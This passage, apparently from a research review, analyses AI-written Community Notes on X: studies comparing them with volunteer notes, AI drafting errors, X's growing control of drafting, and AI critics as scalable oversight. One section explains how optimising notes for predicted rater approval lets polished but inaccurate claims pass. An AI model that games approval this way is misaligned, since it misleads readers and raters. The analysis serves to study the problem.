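The praise for sources has some independent support. Li and Bakker looked up the cited websites in a media-rating organisation's database. On a scale from 0 to 5 for factual reporting, the AI writer's sources averaged 3.48 and the volunteers' 3.21. The database covered only 58% of the AI writer's links and 38% of the volunteers', partly because it doesn't rate social media. Volunteers cited X itself in 18.7% of their notes, and the AI writer did so in 4.2%. For the news agency Reuters, the figures were 1.6% and 7.7%. A link to X can still be a good source, for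 example when it leads to the original of a doctored picture. Human notes that linked to X got higher ratings than other human notes.

The AI notes were also longer, averaging 36 words compared with 27, and harder to read. These differences explain little of their advantage in the centre, which fell only from 0.104 to 0.088 when Li and Bakker adjusted for length, number of links, reading difficulty and tone.

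Subject made more of a difference. At the centre of the viewpoint scale, the AI advantage was 0.170 on health and medicine, 0.145 on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, 0.113 on politics and elections, and 0.074 on wars and foreign affairs. On posts about AI-generated content it was 0.031, too small to distinguish from zero. The writer had no tool for detecting synthetic images, so a weak result is unsurprising. The health result is less certain because on posts with both an AI and a human note it fell to 0.117, with a margin of error that includes zero. The result for conspiracy theories held up on those posts.

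R Street's results by subject need more care because R Street sorted notes by searching for keywords in the note, not in the post. AI notes did best on satire and jokes, where 25.9% became Helpful compared with 6.6% of human notes, which seems to contradict the raters' main complaint. But a note that contains the word "satire" has probably recognised the joke, and one that missed the joke wouldn't mention it and would be filed under another subject.

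### Why R Street's figures favour AI so strongly

R Street's study covers 24 active AI accounts, which wrote 31,464 notes. Its conclusion is the title of the think tank's press release, *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X’s Community Notes Platform*. The study's author, Spence Purnell, worked from X's public data and could not determine who ran the accounts, so he seems to have had no inside help from X. R Street does have a political position, and Purnell uses the results to argue against European-style rules on content moderation and for a federal law that would override some state rules on AI.

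The rates of 18.0% for AI notes and 8.9% for human notes come from different sets of posts. AI writers choose from posts that users have flagged, while volunteers can write about any post, including those few people will see. On the posts in the field study, 18.02% of the human notes became Helpful, which is about twice the human rate across X and the same as R Street's rate for AI notes. The choice of posts could therefore account for the whole gap.

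The comparison isn't exact, because the field study's posts were all in English and an AI writer had already judged that they needed a note. But the choice of posts would also explain why Li and Bakker's writer had a higher Helpful rate than 84.7% of human writers, or 78.4% of those with at least 30 notes, even though it did worse than the human notes on the posts it covered.

Notes arguing that a post is accurate cause a smaller distortion, because X never displays them. They make up 17.6% of the human notes in R Street's data and none of the AI notes. Excluding them raises the rate for human notes from 8.9% to 10.9%.

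R Street's other main measure, the verdict success rate, is the number of Helpful notes divided by the total number of Helpful and Not Helpful notes. It was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes. Purnell introduced this measure so that notes without enough ratings wouldn't count as failures. But it leaves out 80% of AI notes and 87% of human notes, including those that many people rated without reaching agreement, which is a common and important kind of failure in a system that depends on agreement. An AI writer can also raise its rate by deleting notes before they become Not Helpful.

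R Street's largest claim is that better use of raters' time could nearly double the number of Helpful AI notes. Purnell counted 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings, leaving out those that X's program had already blocked as polarising. He assumed that, with enough ratings, these notes would become Helpful at their writers' usual verdict success rates, which gives 6,193 more Helpful notes. In the field study, however, only 29.4% of the AI notes with at least 50 ratings were Helpful. At that rate, the 7,040 notes would yield about 2,070. Even this may be too high, since notes that have attracted many ratings are not a random sample.

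R Street also divided the total number of ratings on all notes by the number of Helpful notes, which gave 304 ratings per Helpful note for AI and 908 for humans. The human figure is three times as high because AI notes became Helpful twice as often and each received about two thirds as many ratings (55 on average, compared with 81). The choice of posts affects how often notes became Helpful, and late arrival affects how many ratings they received.

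The same calculation for the field study gives a much smaller advantage. Its AI notes averaged 59.5 ratings and its human notes 109.9, or about 455 ratings for each Helpful AI note and 610 for each Helpful human note. On the same set of posts, the factor falls from 3.0 to 1.3. The advantage might be larger for X's own writer, which deletes failing notes early.

R Street's estimate that AI writers did fact-checking work worth $577,000 to $3.4 million is weaker still. The range matches the cost of paying an editor $55.11 an hour for 20 minutes to two hours on each of the 31,464 notes, including the 82% that were not Helpful. Counting only the Helpful notes gives about $104,000 to $625,000. R Street also estimates that raters spent $103,500 worth of time on AI notes they considered unnecessary.

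### Other comparisons, including X's own

Other outside analyses cover the whole group of AI writers. Miller and colleagues report that Indicator found higher Helpful rates for AI writers than for humans, both for all notes together and for the median writer. Yilin Gong and Siqi Wu's *Characterizing AI fact-checkers and their contributions on Community Notes* (2026) describes all AI writers on X. Such studies can show whether a result extends beyond one writer, which the field study can't. But any comparison of all AI notes with all human notes has the same problem as R Street's unless it matches the posts.

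In their comparison, Miller and colleagues evaluate their own system, Community Writer, most closely. All six work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI. They are more careful than R Street about what counts as a failure. Their "stable" notes include those that are Helpful, Not Helpful or deleted, as well as undecided notes with at least 10 ratings when they measure the Helpful rate, or 5 when they measure low quality. Because deleted notes count, a writer can't improve its Helpful rate by deleting its failures.

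Among stable notes, the Community Writer had the highest Helpful rate of any group in June 2026. Its lead over other AI writers was narrowly statistically significant ($p = 0.037$). Miller and colleagues didn't match posts across writers, and they acknowledge that they didn't adjust for the different feeds AI writers used.

The Community Writer has also been compared with "top writers". To qualify, a volunteer needs at least 10 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes and a lifetime hit rate of at least 4%. This standard is modest, because an AI writer with a hit rate of 4% could submit only 12 notes a day and would have access only to the smallest feed.

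Miller and colleagues' figures for the share of ratings that went to Helpful notes, 29% for the Community Writer and 17% for top writers, can't be compared with R Street's 304 and 908 ratings per Helpful note. If a volunteer's Helpful note collects 2,000 ratings, it improves the human result on the first measure by raising that share, but worsens it on the second by raising the average number of ratings per Helpful note.

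Whether AI writers reach posts that volunteers miss may matter more to readers than which kind of note does better. Among posts with a Helpful note in June 2026, 42% had no proposed human note, and 30% had no proposed AI note. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that volunteers saw the AI note, found it good enough and decided not to write another. That may be true of some posts, but on others there may have been no volunteer who intended to write a note. The first explanation would mean that AI notes partly replace human effort, and the second that they add to it.

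## Accurate notes that fail and inaccurate notes that pass

All of these comparisons measure how raters responded to a note, not whether the note was true. The human vote can make an inaccurate note public or keep an accurate one hidden.

Rejecting an accurate note is a mistake only if the post misleads people and the note would have corrected them. R Street describes an AI note that correctly placed a public figure at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there, so raters had good reason to reject the note.

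Indicator's *Faked Up 26* roughly counts both problems on the day of the 2024 US election, before X let AI write notes. Only 29% of the posts with a checkable claim carried a Helpful note, and only 67% of the Helpful notes were on posts with a checkable claim. The remaining notes were unnecessary but may not have been false, so the count doesn't show how many displayed notes were wrong. Coordinated groups of raters can also distort the outcome, according to Selvam and colleagues, and X has added protections against them.

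### How writing for approval lets errors through

More accurate notes usually get higher ratings, because raters mark down the errors they notice. But an inaccurate note can also get high ratings if its error is visible only to someone who opens the source.

Suppose 30% of raters on each political side check the source. They mark an accurate note Helpful and an inaccurate one Not Helpful. The other 70% judge by how the note reads. A plainly written note wins over 60% of them, and a polished one 90%. As in the earlier examples, $\mu$ is 0.2, rater intercepts are 0, and the note has enough ratings for the penalty not to matter. The helpfulness scores are then:

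| Note | Plain wording | Polished wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Inaccurate | 0.22 | 0.43 |

The polish adds 0.21 to both notes' scores. The accurate note was already above the threshold of 0.40, so X would have displayed it without the polish. The inaccurate note passes only because of the polish. Bridging doesn't help here, because raters on both sides are equally likely to miss the error and so don't divide over the note.

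An operator who keeps the draft with the highest predicted approval, or who trains a model on predicted approval as in RLCF, favours whatever raises ratings. A sentence that goes slightly beyond its source often reads as clearer and more useful than a careful one. If few raters check the source, the process will tend to select the overstatement, even if nobody intends it. Li and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models improve, because a strong model could assemble evidence that looks solid for nearly any claim.

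The number of inaccurate notes that pass also depends on how many inaccurate drafts reach raters. An operator can send raters fewer of these drafts by checking sources first. X's Community Writer does some source checking, but Miller and colleagues tuned how it writes and deletes notes to maximise the number of Helpful notes, and they report no measure of the notes' accuracy.

### Faulty sourcing in notes that raters approved

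Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, looked for errors that raters had missed. They collected 30,791 English-language health notes from X, written up to August 2025, of which 3,713 had a verdict and suited their study. From these they built a test set of 634 Helpful and 634 Not Helpful notes, all with working links. Their system, CrowdNotes+, puts each note through three checks in a fixed order:

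1. **Relevance:** whether the linked pages give context that helps a reader assess the post's claim.
2. **Correctness:** whether the note represents those pages without errors, exaggeration or misleading framing.
3. **Helpfulness:** whether the note helps readers understand or evaluate the post, by X's own criteria.

A note that fails one check doesn't go on to the next, so good writing can't make up for bad evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ran the first two checks. For the third, Wu and colleagues trained a small medical model, HealthJudge, on the crowd's past verdicts. Its verdicts matched the crowd's on about 81% of notes that were not in its training data.

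The percentages that Wu and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of notes:

| Notes remaining | Rated Helpful | Rated Not Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 634 | 634 |
| After relevance | 566 | 453 |
| After correctness | 477 | 281 |
| After helpfulness | 464 | 35 |

About a quarter of the Helpful notes, 157 of 634, failed because of their sources. One was on a post claiming that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. The note linked to a page from the association about preventing heart disease, which didn't mention vaccines. Two human experts reviewed the 89 notes that passed the relevance check but failed on correctness. They found claims that the sources didn't support, misread sources and conclusions that were too broad.

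A note that fails these checks may still be true. A writer can be right that the association never issued such a warning and still link to the wrong page. An earlier study in the medical journal JAMA, which did ask experts about accuracy, gave a much better result. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* describes how reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, assessed a random sample of 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022. According to Miller and colleagues, the reviewers found 97% entirely accurate. Both results could be right if many volunteers get the facts right but document them poorly. The two studies also used different samples, and the lower figure relies on GPT-4.1's judgment.

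In the version published in July 2026, Wu and colleagues conclude that voters "frequently conflate stylistic fluency with factual accuracy". Their data show that raters approved notes with faulty sourcing, but not that fluent writing was the reason. Raters may not have opened the links, or may already have known that the post was false. To test the effect of style, researchers would have to show raters the same facts in better and worse prose. Volunteers wrote all the notes in the table, so the data also don't show whether machine-written prose makes raters more lenient.

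The table also contains possible cases of the opposite error. Of the notes the crowd rejected, 281 (44%) passed both source checks. HealthJudge also rejected all but 35 of these, but this is weak evidence that the crowd was right, because HealthJudge had learned from the crowd's verdicts. Some of the 281 were probably unnecessary or badly written, and others may have deserved to appear.

Machine drafting could also reduce errors. Wu and colleagues had language models write new notes from the links that volunteers had used in the Helpful notes. With OpenAI's o3, 87.7% of the new notes passed both source checks, compared with 75.2% of the volunteers' notes. Small models, with eight billion parameters, did worse than the volunteers, at 57% to 70%. A language model graded these notes, and it may favour machine prose. The test also used general and medical models that had not been trained on rater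 approval, so it is weak evidence of how a model optimised for ratings would perform.

### Errors in AI notes

In October 2025, the AI writer Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note saying that an MSNBC clip of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017. According to CJR, the BBC and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, confirmed that the video was from that month's protest. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see it and screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a now-deleted post on them, and people publicly accused MSNBC of manipulation. The AI writer later acknowledged the mistake.

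CJR also found an AI note that called Donald Trump a "private citizen" during his second term, as well as the one that gave 2021 as the end of his presidency. Raters rejected both. The vote kept all three errors off the posts, but the Boston case shows that a wrong draft can do harm without reaching Helpful status, because thousands of contributors can see and share it. A low error rate among drafts therefore matters even if raters are good at catching errors.

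These cases don't show how often raters miss an error, because journalists are more likely to hear about errors that someone caught. Finding out would take an audit in which experts checked a random sample of displayed AI notes against the evidence, and no one seems to have published one. The field study by Li and Bakker, R Street's study and X's own evaluation all measure ratings, and the JAMA study predates AI writers. By mid-2026, AI writers produced about half of the notes the public saw, and the share of those notes that are wrong is unknown.

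### The Los Angeles vote count

Wrongly hidden notes are easier to study because X releases the notes that raters did not approve for display. In October 2026, NewsGuard reported that X had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims NewsGuard had identified about the US midterm elections. Only 13 of the posts carried a note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). The 93.1% figure combines posts on which nobody proposed a note, posts whose notes got too few ratings and posts on which raters disagreed.

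A case from June 2026 shows the disagreement clearly. On the night after the Los Angeles mayoral primary, the Associated Press's automated feed published a new batch of votes in two steps. The first added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates, including the incumbent, Karen Bass. The second, sixty seconds later, updated the group that included the conservative challenger Spencer Pratt. Across the two steps, Pratt received 21,870 votes, more than Bass or any other named rival. But someone had taken a screenshot between the two steps, and posts soon spread the claim that Pratt had received none of 24,000 ballots.

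The claim was easy to check. The county published its results, Poynter ran a fact-check about the data lag, and the Trump administration's own federal prosecutor in Los Angeles reviewed the records and called the claim false. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) reports finding 60 notes about the claim on 29 posts in X's public data. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Of the notes, 51 corrected the claim and eight defended it, but none of the 60 reached Helpful status.

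AI writers produced 13 of the accurate notes and humans wrote most of the others, so the failure doesn't seem to depend on who wrote them. A Toronto Metropolitan University dashboard that separates notes with few ratings from notes on which raters are deadlocked put nearly all of them in the deadlocked group, so a shortage of ratings didn't cause the failure either.

X's Collaborative Notes tool revises its drafts after feedback. Its first version on the original viral post wrongly described a batch in which Pratt received no votes while others did, citing NBC News and Wikipedia. As DiResta reconstructs it, the tool had verified that the screenshot matched what news sites had briefly displayed, but had not verified the claim people were drawing from it. Later versions were accurate. Raters approved neither the wrong versions nor the corrections, so the same rule kept both from being shown.

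### Why better wording could not settle the dispute

A skilled writer can remove a mocking remark from a note, add a better source or merge two partial corrections. These edits win over raters who dislike the note despite accepting the facts, but not raters who believe the rumour it corrects, since any accurate note contradicts them.

Suppose a post's raters are split evenly between two sides, and a share $d$ of one side believes the rumour and marks every correction Not Helpful. Everyone else marks the note Helpful with probability $q$, which rises with the quality of the note. With $\mu$ at 0.2 and the same simplifications as before, the helpfulness score is

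$$\frac{q + q(1-d)}{2} - 0.2 = q\left(1 - \frac{d}{2}\right) - 0.2$$

A good note, with a $q$ of 0.8, reaches 0.40 only if no more than half of that side believes the rumour. A perfect note, with a $q$ of 1, can reach it when up to 80% do. Between those limits, better drafting can determine whether a note passes. Above 80%, no accurate correction can pass, however well written.

X's program is stricter than this formula. R Street describes a filter that blocks notes whose early ratings split sharply by viewpoint, even if most of the ratings are favourable. R Street says better notes alone can't overcome this limit, and points out that it most affects corrections about war and politics, where they may be most valuable.

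Yet R Street also found that 15.8% of AI notes on politics became Helpful, compared with 5.7% of human ones, and concludes that AI writers can extend corrections to contested topics. As with R Street's overall figures, the choice of posts probably inflates the difference. Still, many political notes fail because of their tone or sources, and neutral drafting should help with those, whereas the Los Angeles notes failed because many raters seem to have been unwilling to give up the claim being corrected.

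A writer can get around the limit by claiming less. A note stating only that the feed had updated in two steps might provoke fewer people who believe the rumour, but some readers would not realise that the note refutes it. Training on approval would push a model to write such notes on the posts where a clear correction matters most.

Displaying notes without agreement would also have a drawback. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* suggests that people may trust Community Notes partly because it stays out of the most controversial disputes, and that confidence could fall if notes appeared more often. If so, keeping some accurate notes hidden helps make the displayed ones credible. That is a reason to keep requiring agreement, but it doesn't help people who see a false claim about an election without a correction.

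Professional fact-checkers would rather divide the work. In *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 of them, who worried about AI notes with invented sources and fluent but misleading text. The paper proposes that AI sort incoming posts, contributors handle simpler claims with AI help, and professionals investigate complex or high-stakes ones. The professionals could then reach a finding on a vote count without waiting for partisans to agree. But a crowd system was created partly because people distrusted professional fact-checkers, and the interviewees have a stake in keeping their role.

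### An AI writer for election claims

After the Los Angeles case, DiResta built her own AI note writer for the midterms. It monitors requests about US elections and uses several models to select posts, draft notes and check each other's work. She approves each note before submission. In her October 2026 account, she reports two obstacles, getting raters to agree and obtaining the facts.

Routine claims, such as when polling places close, are fairly easy to check on official websites. Rumours about something that has just happened are harder to check because someone with knowledge of the events has to investigate first, and on election day the officials who could do so are busy running the election. Many state and local government sites also block automated access. Officials sometimes reply on Facebook or X, where a person can read the answer, but a language model drafting notes often can't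 unless its operator pays for access. Without that access, the model can't use the information until a journalist or fact-checker publishes it elsewhere.

This delay can also produce inaccurate notes. In the first hours of the Los Angeles rumour, much of what a search could find was the rumour itself. According to DiResta, Grok first called the result anomalous, though it said the data might be incomplete, and it clearly disputed the rumour only after corrections had appeared online. A few contributors submitted notes citing Grok's early answers as proof. An AI writer has less evidence to work from when it answers quickly, but if it waits, its note may miss most of the post's readers.

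### AI help for raters

Raters may approve notes containing errors they haven't noticed, and one remedy is to make checking easier. Li and colleagues propose giving raters two AI critics. One looks for misrepresented sources, counter-evidence and gaps in the note's argument, while the other defends the note. The rater reads both sides and then votes. AI safety researchers call this scalable oversight, meaning structured help that lets people supervise systems that may be faster or more persuasive than they are.

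In the invented example with polished wording, the inaccurate note passed with a score of 0.43 when 30% of raters checked the source. If the critics raised that share to 50%, the inaccurate note's score would fall to 0.25, while the accurate note's would stay at about 0.75. Helping raters could therefore block the inaccurate note while still letting the accurate one pass.

Li and colleagues present this as a research direction and report no test of it. CrowdNotes+ tests part of the idea. In that study, GPT-4.1 flagged source problems in 157 notes that raters had approved, but no rater saw the flags, so the study can't show whether they would have changed any votes. A direct test would randomly assign raters to see notes with or without the critics' comments, include some notes with known errors, and count the inaccurate notes that pass and the accurate notes that fail.

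The critics could make the second error worse, because one of them has to argue against every note, including the correct ones. In the Los Angeles case, that critic would have given people who believed the claim an argument for rejecting an accurate correction. The critics may also miss what the writer missed if they run on the same model or search the same incomplete news.

One objection is that this gives the judgment back to machines. It applies most clearly to a different proposal, from R Street, for AI raters that would represent several political perspectives and make a first assessment of each note. R Street would label these ratings and give them less weight than human ones, but they would still count toward the outcome, which Li and colleagues want to leave to people.

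With critics, only people vote, but that alone doesn't answer the objection. The scoring model treats agreement between opposing raters as a sign of quality because they normally form their opinions separately. If raters on both sides follow the same critic, the model will count one machine's opinion, including any mistakes, as broad human agreement.

How much the raters judge for themselves therefore depends on what the critics show them. Raters may defer to a critic that just calls a note "inaccurate", but they can see the mismatch if it puts the note's claim next to the relevant passage of the source. X could also hide the critics' output from a random share of raters and compare the votes. If the two groups differed sharply, experts could check a sample of the disputed notes to find out whether the critics were exposing errors or influencing votes without exposing errors.

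## Who controls the drafting

Raters can judge only the notes that someone has written. Li and colleagues think this does little harm because, they argue, people trust Community Notes on account of who evaluates the notes, not who drafts them. They report no test of this claim. It also concerns only trust, and a drafter can gain power over what the public reads without losing anyone's trust. In 2026 one operator, X itself, came to write more than half of the notes the public sees.

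### What a vote on each note leaves to the drafter

Suppose someone posts that a new mayor is to blame for a doubling of murders in her city. One note could give the correct figure, another could point out that the rise began before she took office, and a third could explain that the police had changed how they count murders. All three may be accurate and acceptable to both political sides, but each leaves readers with a different impression. If an AI writer submits only the first, raters can't choose the others unless a volunteer writes them.

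Bridging makes it hard for a drafter to get openly partisan wording approved, since raters on one side would reject it. It does much less to prevent a partisan choice of posts, because raters judge one note at a time. Suppose supporters of two parties each publish 1,000 misleading posts, and an AI writer proposes accurate, neutral notes on 800 from one party and 200 from the other. Even if every rater judges fairly and 10% of the notes pass in both cases, 80 corrections appear under one party's posts and 20 under the other's.

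Volunteers have political preferences too, but about 40,000 of them write notes in a given month, so their preferences partly cancel out, unlike those of a single operator. Miller and colleagues break down the sources of Helpful notes by topic but not by the political side of the posts, so their figures can't show whether X's writer has a political bias.

Machine and human drafters make different choices. R Street found that AI notes relied on news agencies and fact-checkers such as Reuters and Snopes, while the sites volunteers cited most often included X's pages and a service that detects cryptocurrency scams. AI writers tagged the post as manipulated media in 39.4% of their notes, compared with 13.3% of volunteers' notes. According to Indicator, the languages and topics of AI notes also reflect biases in the AI writers' algorithmic setup.

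X says its users set the agenda because their requests and replies determine which posts AI writers receive. This gives users some influence, but 26.6% of the posts with a Helpful human note in June never entered even the largest feed, so AI writers could not propose notes on them. The operator also chooses among the posts that AI writers do receive.

### How X came to write most of the notes

Drafting was concentrated even before AI writers. Research by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, described in Fortune (2025), found that the most prolific English-language contributor was a bot-like account that warned about cryptocurrency scams. It had submitted more than 43,000 notes by March 2025, but only 3.1% of them went live. This was probably the automated account that Indicator linked to Web3 Antivirus, a cybersecurity startup. The case supports Li and colleagues, since volume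 did not get most of the account's notes past the raters.

The newer AI writers produced many notes that raters were willing to approve. In November 2025, Mantzarlis wrote that AI writers weren't replacing humans yet. By May 2026, Indicator was describing a takeover by "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", after interviewing sources who included several current and former X employees.

That description turned out to be mostly wrong. *Briefing*, which DiResta (2026) wrote with two Indicator journalists, reported that X runs the six accounts that dominate AI note writing. Those accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes in September. The evidence came from Miller and colleagues' paper, the Community Writer's code and a public thread by Baxter. According to the paper, the code lists accounts that X has used for the writer and for other maintenance and development work. The attribution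 therefore rests on X's own disclosures, but the list can include accounts that never wrote public notes.

The counts below show how quickly the share grew.

| Period | Writers counted | Share of Helpful notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Eight AI accounts | 5–10% of those visible each day | Columbia Journalism Review |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 13.9% | R Street |
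| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
| June 2026 | X's Community Writer | 52% | Miller and colleagues |
| September 2026 | X's Community Writer | 55% | DiResta |

The last two rows cover X's writer alone, so the share for all AI writers was somewhat higher. The Community Writer's notes also accounted for 55% of views of Helpful notes in June, partly because they tended to appear earlier.

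The new information also weakens one of R Street's policy arguments. R Street wrote that small operators, often individuals, ran the most productive AI writers, and that a patchwork of state AI laws would burden them. In the same study, R Street acknowledged that it could not determine who ran the accounts. If X already owned the leading ones, the argument loses its main example. Small operators do exist, however, as Young, Mahadevan and DiResta have all built their own AI writers.

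X's role also matters for Li and colleagues' claim. The label on the rating form identifies a note as AI-generated, but DiResta reports that X's role was not previously clear. Most raters who approved these notes before the autumn therefore can't have known that the notes were X's own work. Their votes are weak evidence that the author's identity doesn't matter. Comparing ratings of the six accounts' notes before and after the disclosure would be a start, but a better test would show readers the same notes while varying what they learn about who wrote them and who approved them.

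### Equal rules and unequal means

X argues that its AI writer gets no special treatment. Miller and colleagues stress that it works under the same rules as any other AI writer and that its code is public, as are the scoring program, the notes and the ratings. Raters also reject or ignore most of the notes it submits. These are real constraints, and the open data allow outsiders to measure X's dominance.

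Equal rules still favour an operator with more money. DiResta estimates that X's six accounts produced about 240,000 drafts in June, of which about 3,600, or one in 66, became Helpful notes. An unpaid outsider would struggle to afford that much drafting. Posts on X are often the best source for a correction, but an outsider has to pay for access to them or for Grok, which DiResta says X's engineers can use for free. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for operating costs when they compared AI writers.

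X also writes the rules for its own note writer. It designed the quota, which rewards accurate prediction of ratings, and it trained a Grok model on Community Notes data. Its terms may prevent other operators from training models on that data. Li and colleagues imagined an open interface where notes would compete on "a level playing field". The formal rules come close to that, but the resources behind the notes are unequal.

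X's share comes more from volume than from unusually good notes. The Community Writer proposed 41% of all notes in June, so an average success rate would have given it 41% of the Helpful ones. Its above-average rate raised that to 52%. DiResta found that, counting deleted notes, about 9% of the six accounts' notes become Helpful, which is similar to the rate for other leading AI writers and lower than the rate for some of the most prolific volunteers.

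Speed adds to X's advantage. DiResta found that when another AI writer also proposes a note on a post, X's note is there first 90% of the time. Early notes have longer to collect ratings, so a rival's equally good note may fail because it came second.

### Added to human notes or in place of them

X's dominance would matter less to volunteers if its notes only filled gaps. R Street concluded that AI notes added to human notes rather than replacing them, because the number of human notes stayed between about 54,000 and 70,000 a month through March 2026. But R Street's study ended before the largest change. AI writers produced 12.7% of proposed notes in March, and by June the Community Writer alone produced 41%.

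Miller and colleagues point to the 86% growth in Helpful notes. For every 100 Helpful notes a day just before AI writers joined, there were 186 in September 2026. X's accounts wrote 55% of those, or about 102, which leaves 84 for all volunteers and all other AI writers together. If the September share also applies to the slightly different period behind the 86% figure, Helpful notes by humans had fallen by at least 16%.

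The June figures suggest that volunteers were still writing but succeeding less often. According to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer submitted notes on about 40,000 posts in 28 days and got Helpful notes on about 3,640. Dividing by its shares of 41% and 52% gives rough totals for everyone else, which can be set against R Street's data:

| Notes per day | Humans, September 2025 to March 2026 | Everyone except X's writer, June 2026 |
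|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 1,920 | 2,060 |
| Helpful | 170 | 120 |
| Share that became Helpful | 8.9% | 5.8% |

The June numbers are approximate because they count posts, and a post can have more than one note. They also include other AI writers, so the human numbers were a little lower. Even so, the number of proposals had hardly changed, while Helpful notes had dropped by about 30%.

Competition for ratings could explain part of the drop. The total number of ratings on X hardly changed between late 2025 and early 2026, and the Community Writer's notes received 22% of ratings in June. If the total was still the same in June, all other notes together received about a fifth fewer ratings. AI notes can therefore displace human ones without discouraging anyone from writing.

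There are other possible causes. The share of notes that become Helpful has been falling since 2024, before X admitted AI writers. People can also ask Grok directly. Indicator cites an estimate that people on X made almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival chatbot between March and September 2025. It also describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou on whether such use reduces participation in Community Notes.

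Readers still got more notes overall. If the number of human Helpful notes would have stayed level without AI notes, X's writer replaced about one human note for every six it added, based on the September figures, or about two for every five, based on the June figures.

### Why no volunteer wrote a note

The dispute centres on the 42% of posts with a Helpful note but no human proposal. Miller and colleagues also report that 41% of posts with a Helpful note had no Helpful note from an AI writer, so the other 59% had at least one. On about 70% of those (42 out of 59), no volunteer had proposed a note.

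Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as a sign that volunteers were satisfied with the AI note and saw no need for another. That is a form of displacement, though possibly a harmless one, since satisfied volunteers can spend the time on other posts. A less favourable reading is that volunteers see there is already a note, assume theirs would get few ratings and give up, even if they could have written a better one. Some of these posts may also never have interested any volunteer.

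X's public data show who rated each note, so a researcher could partly test this by counting the active writers who rated the AI note Helpful on those posts and then wrote no note of their own. A high count would support X's reading. If active writers had rarely rated the AI note, satisfaction would be a poor explanation. R Street also calls for research that links AI and human notes on the same posts.

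An experiment would give a clearer answer. X could delay AI notes by a day on a random sample of the posts for which its AI writer has an acceptable draft. If volunteers got Helpful notes on 10% of the delayed posts and 4% of the others, AI notes would be displacing human ones on 6% of such posts. Some misleading posts would stay uncorrected for longer. X already uses random assignment to submit a second model's notes on 10% of posts.

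### What happens to the human writers

Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number of displayed notes. That number reflects raters' approval, but it also rises when an operator submits more notes. Coleman added that the most active contributors appreciate AI writers and have asked for features for them, which X has built.

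His account of these contributors comes from the company, and there is little other evidence of their views. About 5% of the suggestions on Collaborative Notes objected to the use of AI in Community Notes, but people who dislike AI notes may avoid the feature altogether. DiResta, who signed up as a rater in 2022 and now runs an AI writer, supports the system but argues that X has taken back much of the power it had given users.

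Li and colleagues warned that volunteers might lose their sense of ownership once machines did most of the writing, and that raters might then leave too. The June estimate shows no collapse in human writing, but newcomers were already leaving sooner before AI writers produced many notes, and the total can stay steady while depending more and more on a few committed people. A lower success rate could make that worse, since volunteers are unpaid and having a note displayed is one of their few rewards.

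Losing volunteer writers would also remove the main check on which topics AI writers cover. Li and colleagues expect volunteers to expose gaps and biases in AI output by writing about what it misses. In June, 30% of posts with a Helpful note had no AI proposal, not even a deleted one, so raters had a correction to approve only because a volunteer had written it. Miller and colleagues find that human notes often do well on fast-moving stories and on subjects that need nuanced understanding.

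## Machine-drafted statements in earlier group decisions and AI rule-making

Before X allowed AI writers, researchers had asked divided groups to judge text written by a language model. Most of this text stated political opinions, so raters could not settle a disagreement by checking a source. Supernotes builds on two such projects, and others have applied similar methods to the rules that AI systems follow.

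### Consensus statements for small groups

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, to write statements that a small group would endorse. Groups of four or five UK residents each wrote short opinions on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits. The model used these opinions to write 16 candidate statements. A reward model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each candidate, and the group then used a seven-point scale to rate the candidate with the best combined prediction.

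Supernotes follows the same sequence but uses a simulated jury. Bakker and colleagues predicted each person's reaction from what that person had just written on the same question, then asked those people to judge the result.

They combined the predictions with a formula from welfare economics. If $u_1$ to $u_n$ are the predicted agreements of the $n$ members, the candidate's score $W$ is found, for any $\alpha$ other than 1, from

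$$W^{1-\alpha} = \frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight the least satisfied members get. At $\alpha = 0$ the score is the plain average, and as $\alpha$ grows the score approaches the lowest prediction in the group. Suppose five members would rate one statement 6, 6, 6, 6 and 2, and another 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. The first statement has the higher average, 5.2 to 4.8, but the second has the higher minimum, 4 to 2.

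The choice of $\alpha$ made no reliable difference to average agreement or to the strongest dissenter's agreement. The Supernotes experiments did not compare predicting agreement across viewpoints with predicting popularity, and this result is the closest thing to that comparison. It is weak evidence, because in about half the rounds everyone had started on the same side of the question.

Choosing among drafts increased agreement, but training the model increased it more. Participants agreed somewhat more with the selected statements than with single drafts from the same trained model, and much more with those single drafts than with statements from a Chinchilla model without this training that was given a few examples. When they compared their favourite machine statement with their favourite opinion from another member, they preferred the machine statement 65% of the time. This comparison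 favours the machine because the members had been arguing for their own views, not looking for a compromise.

In 40.8% of rounds where members started on different sides, all of them at least mildly agreed with a machine statement. The example about speed limits illustrates this kind of compromise. Two participants thought the limits were mostly fine, and one wanted them lowered to reduce pollution and deaths. The machine's statement called the current limits appropriate, but addressed the third participant's concerns by proposing stricter enforcement and more education about fuel use and pollution.

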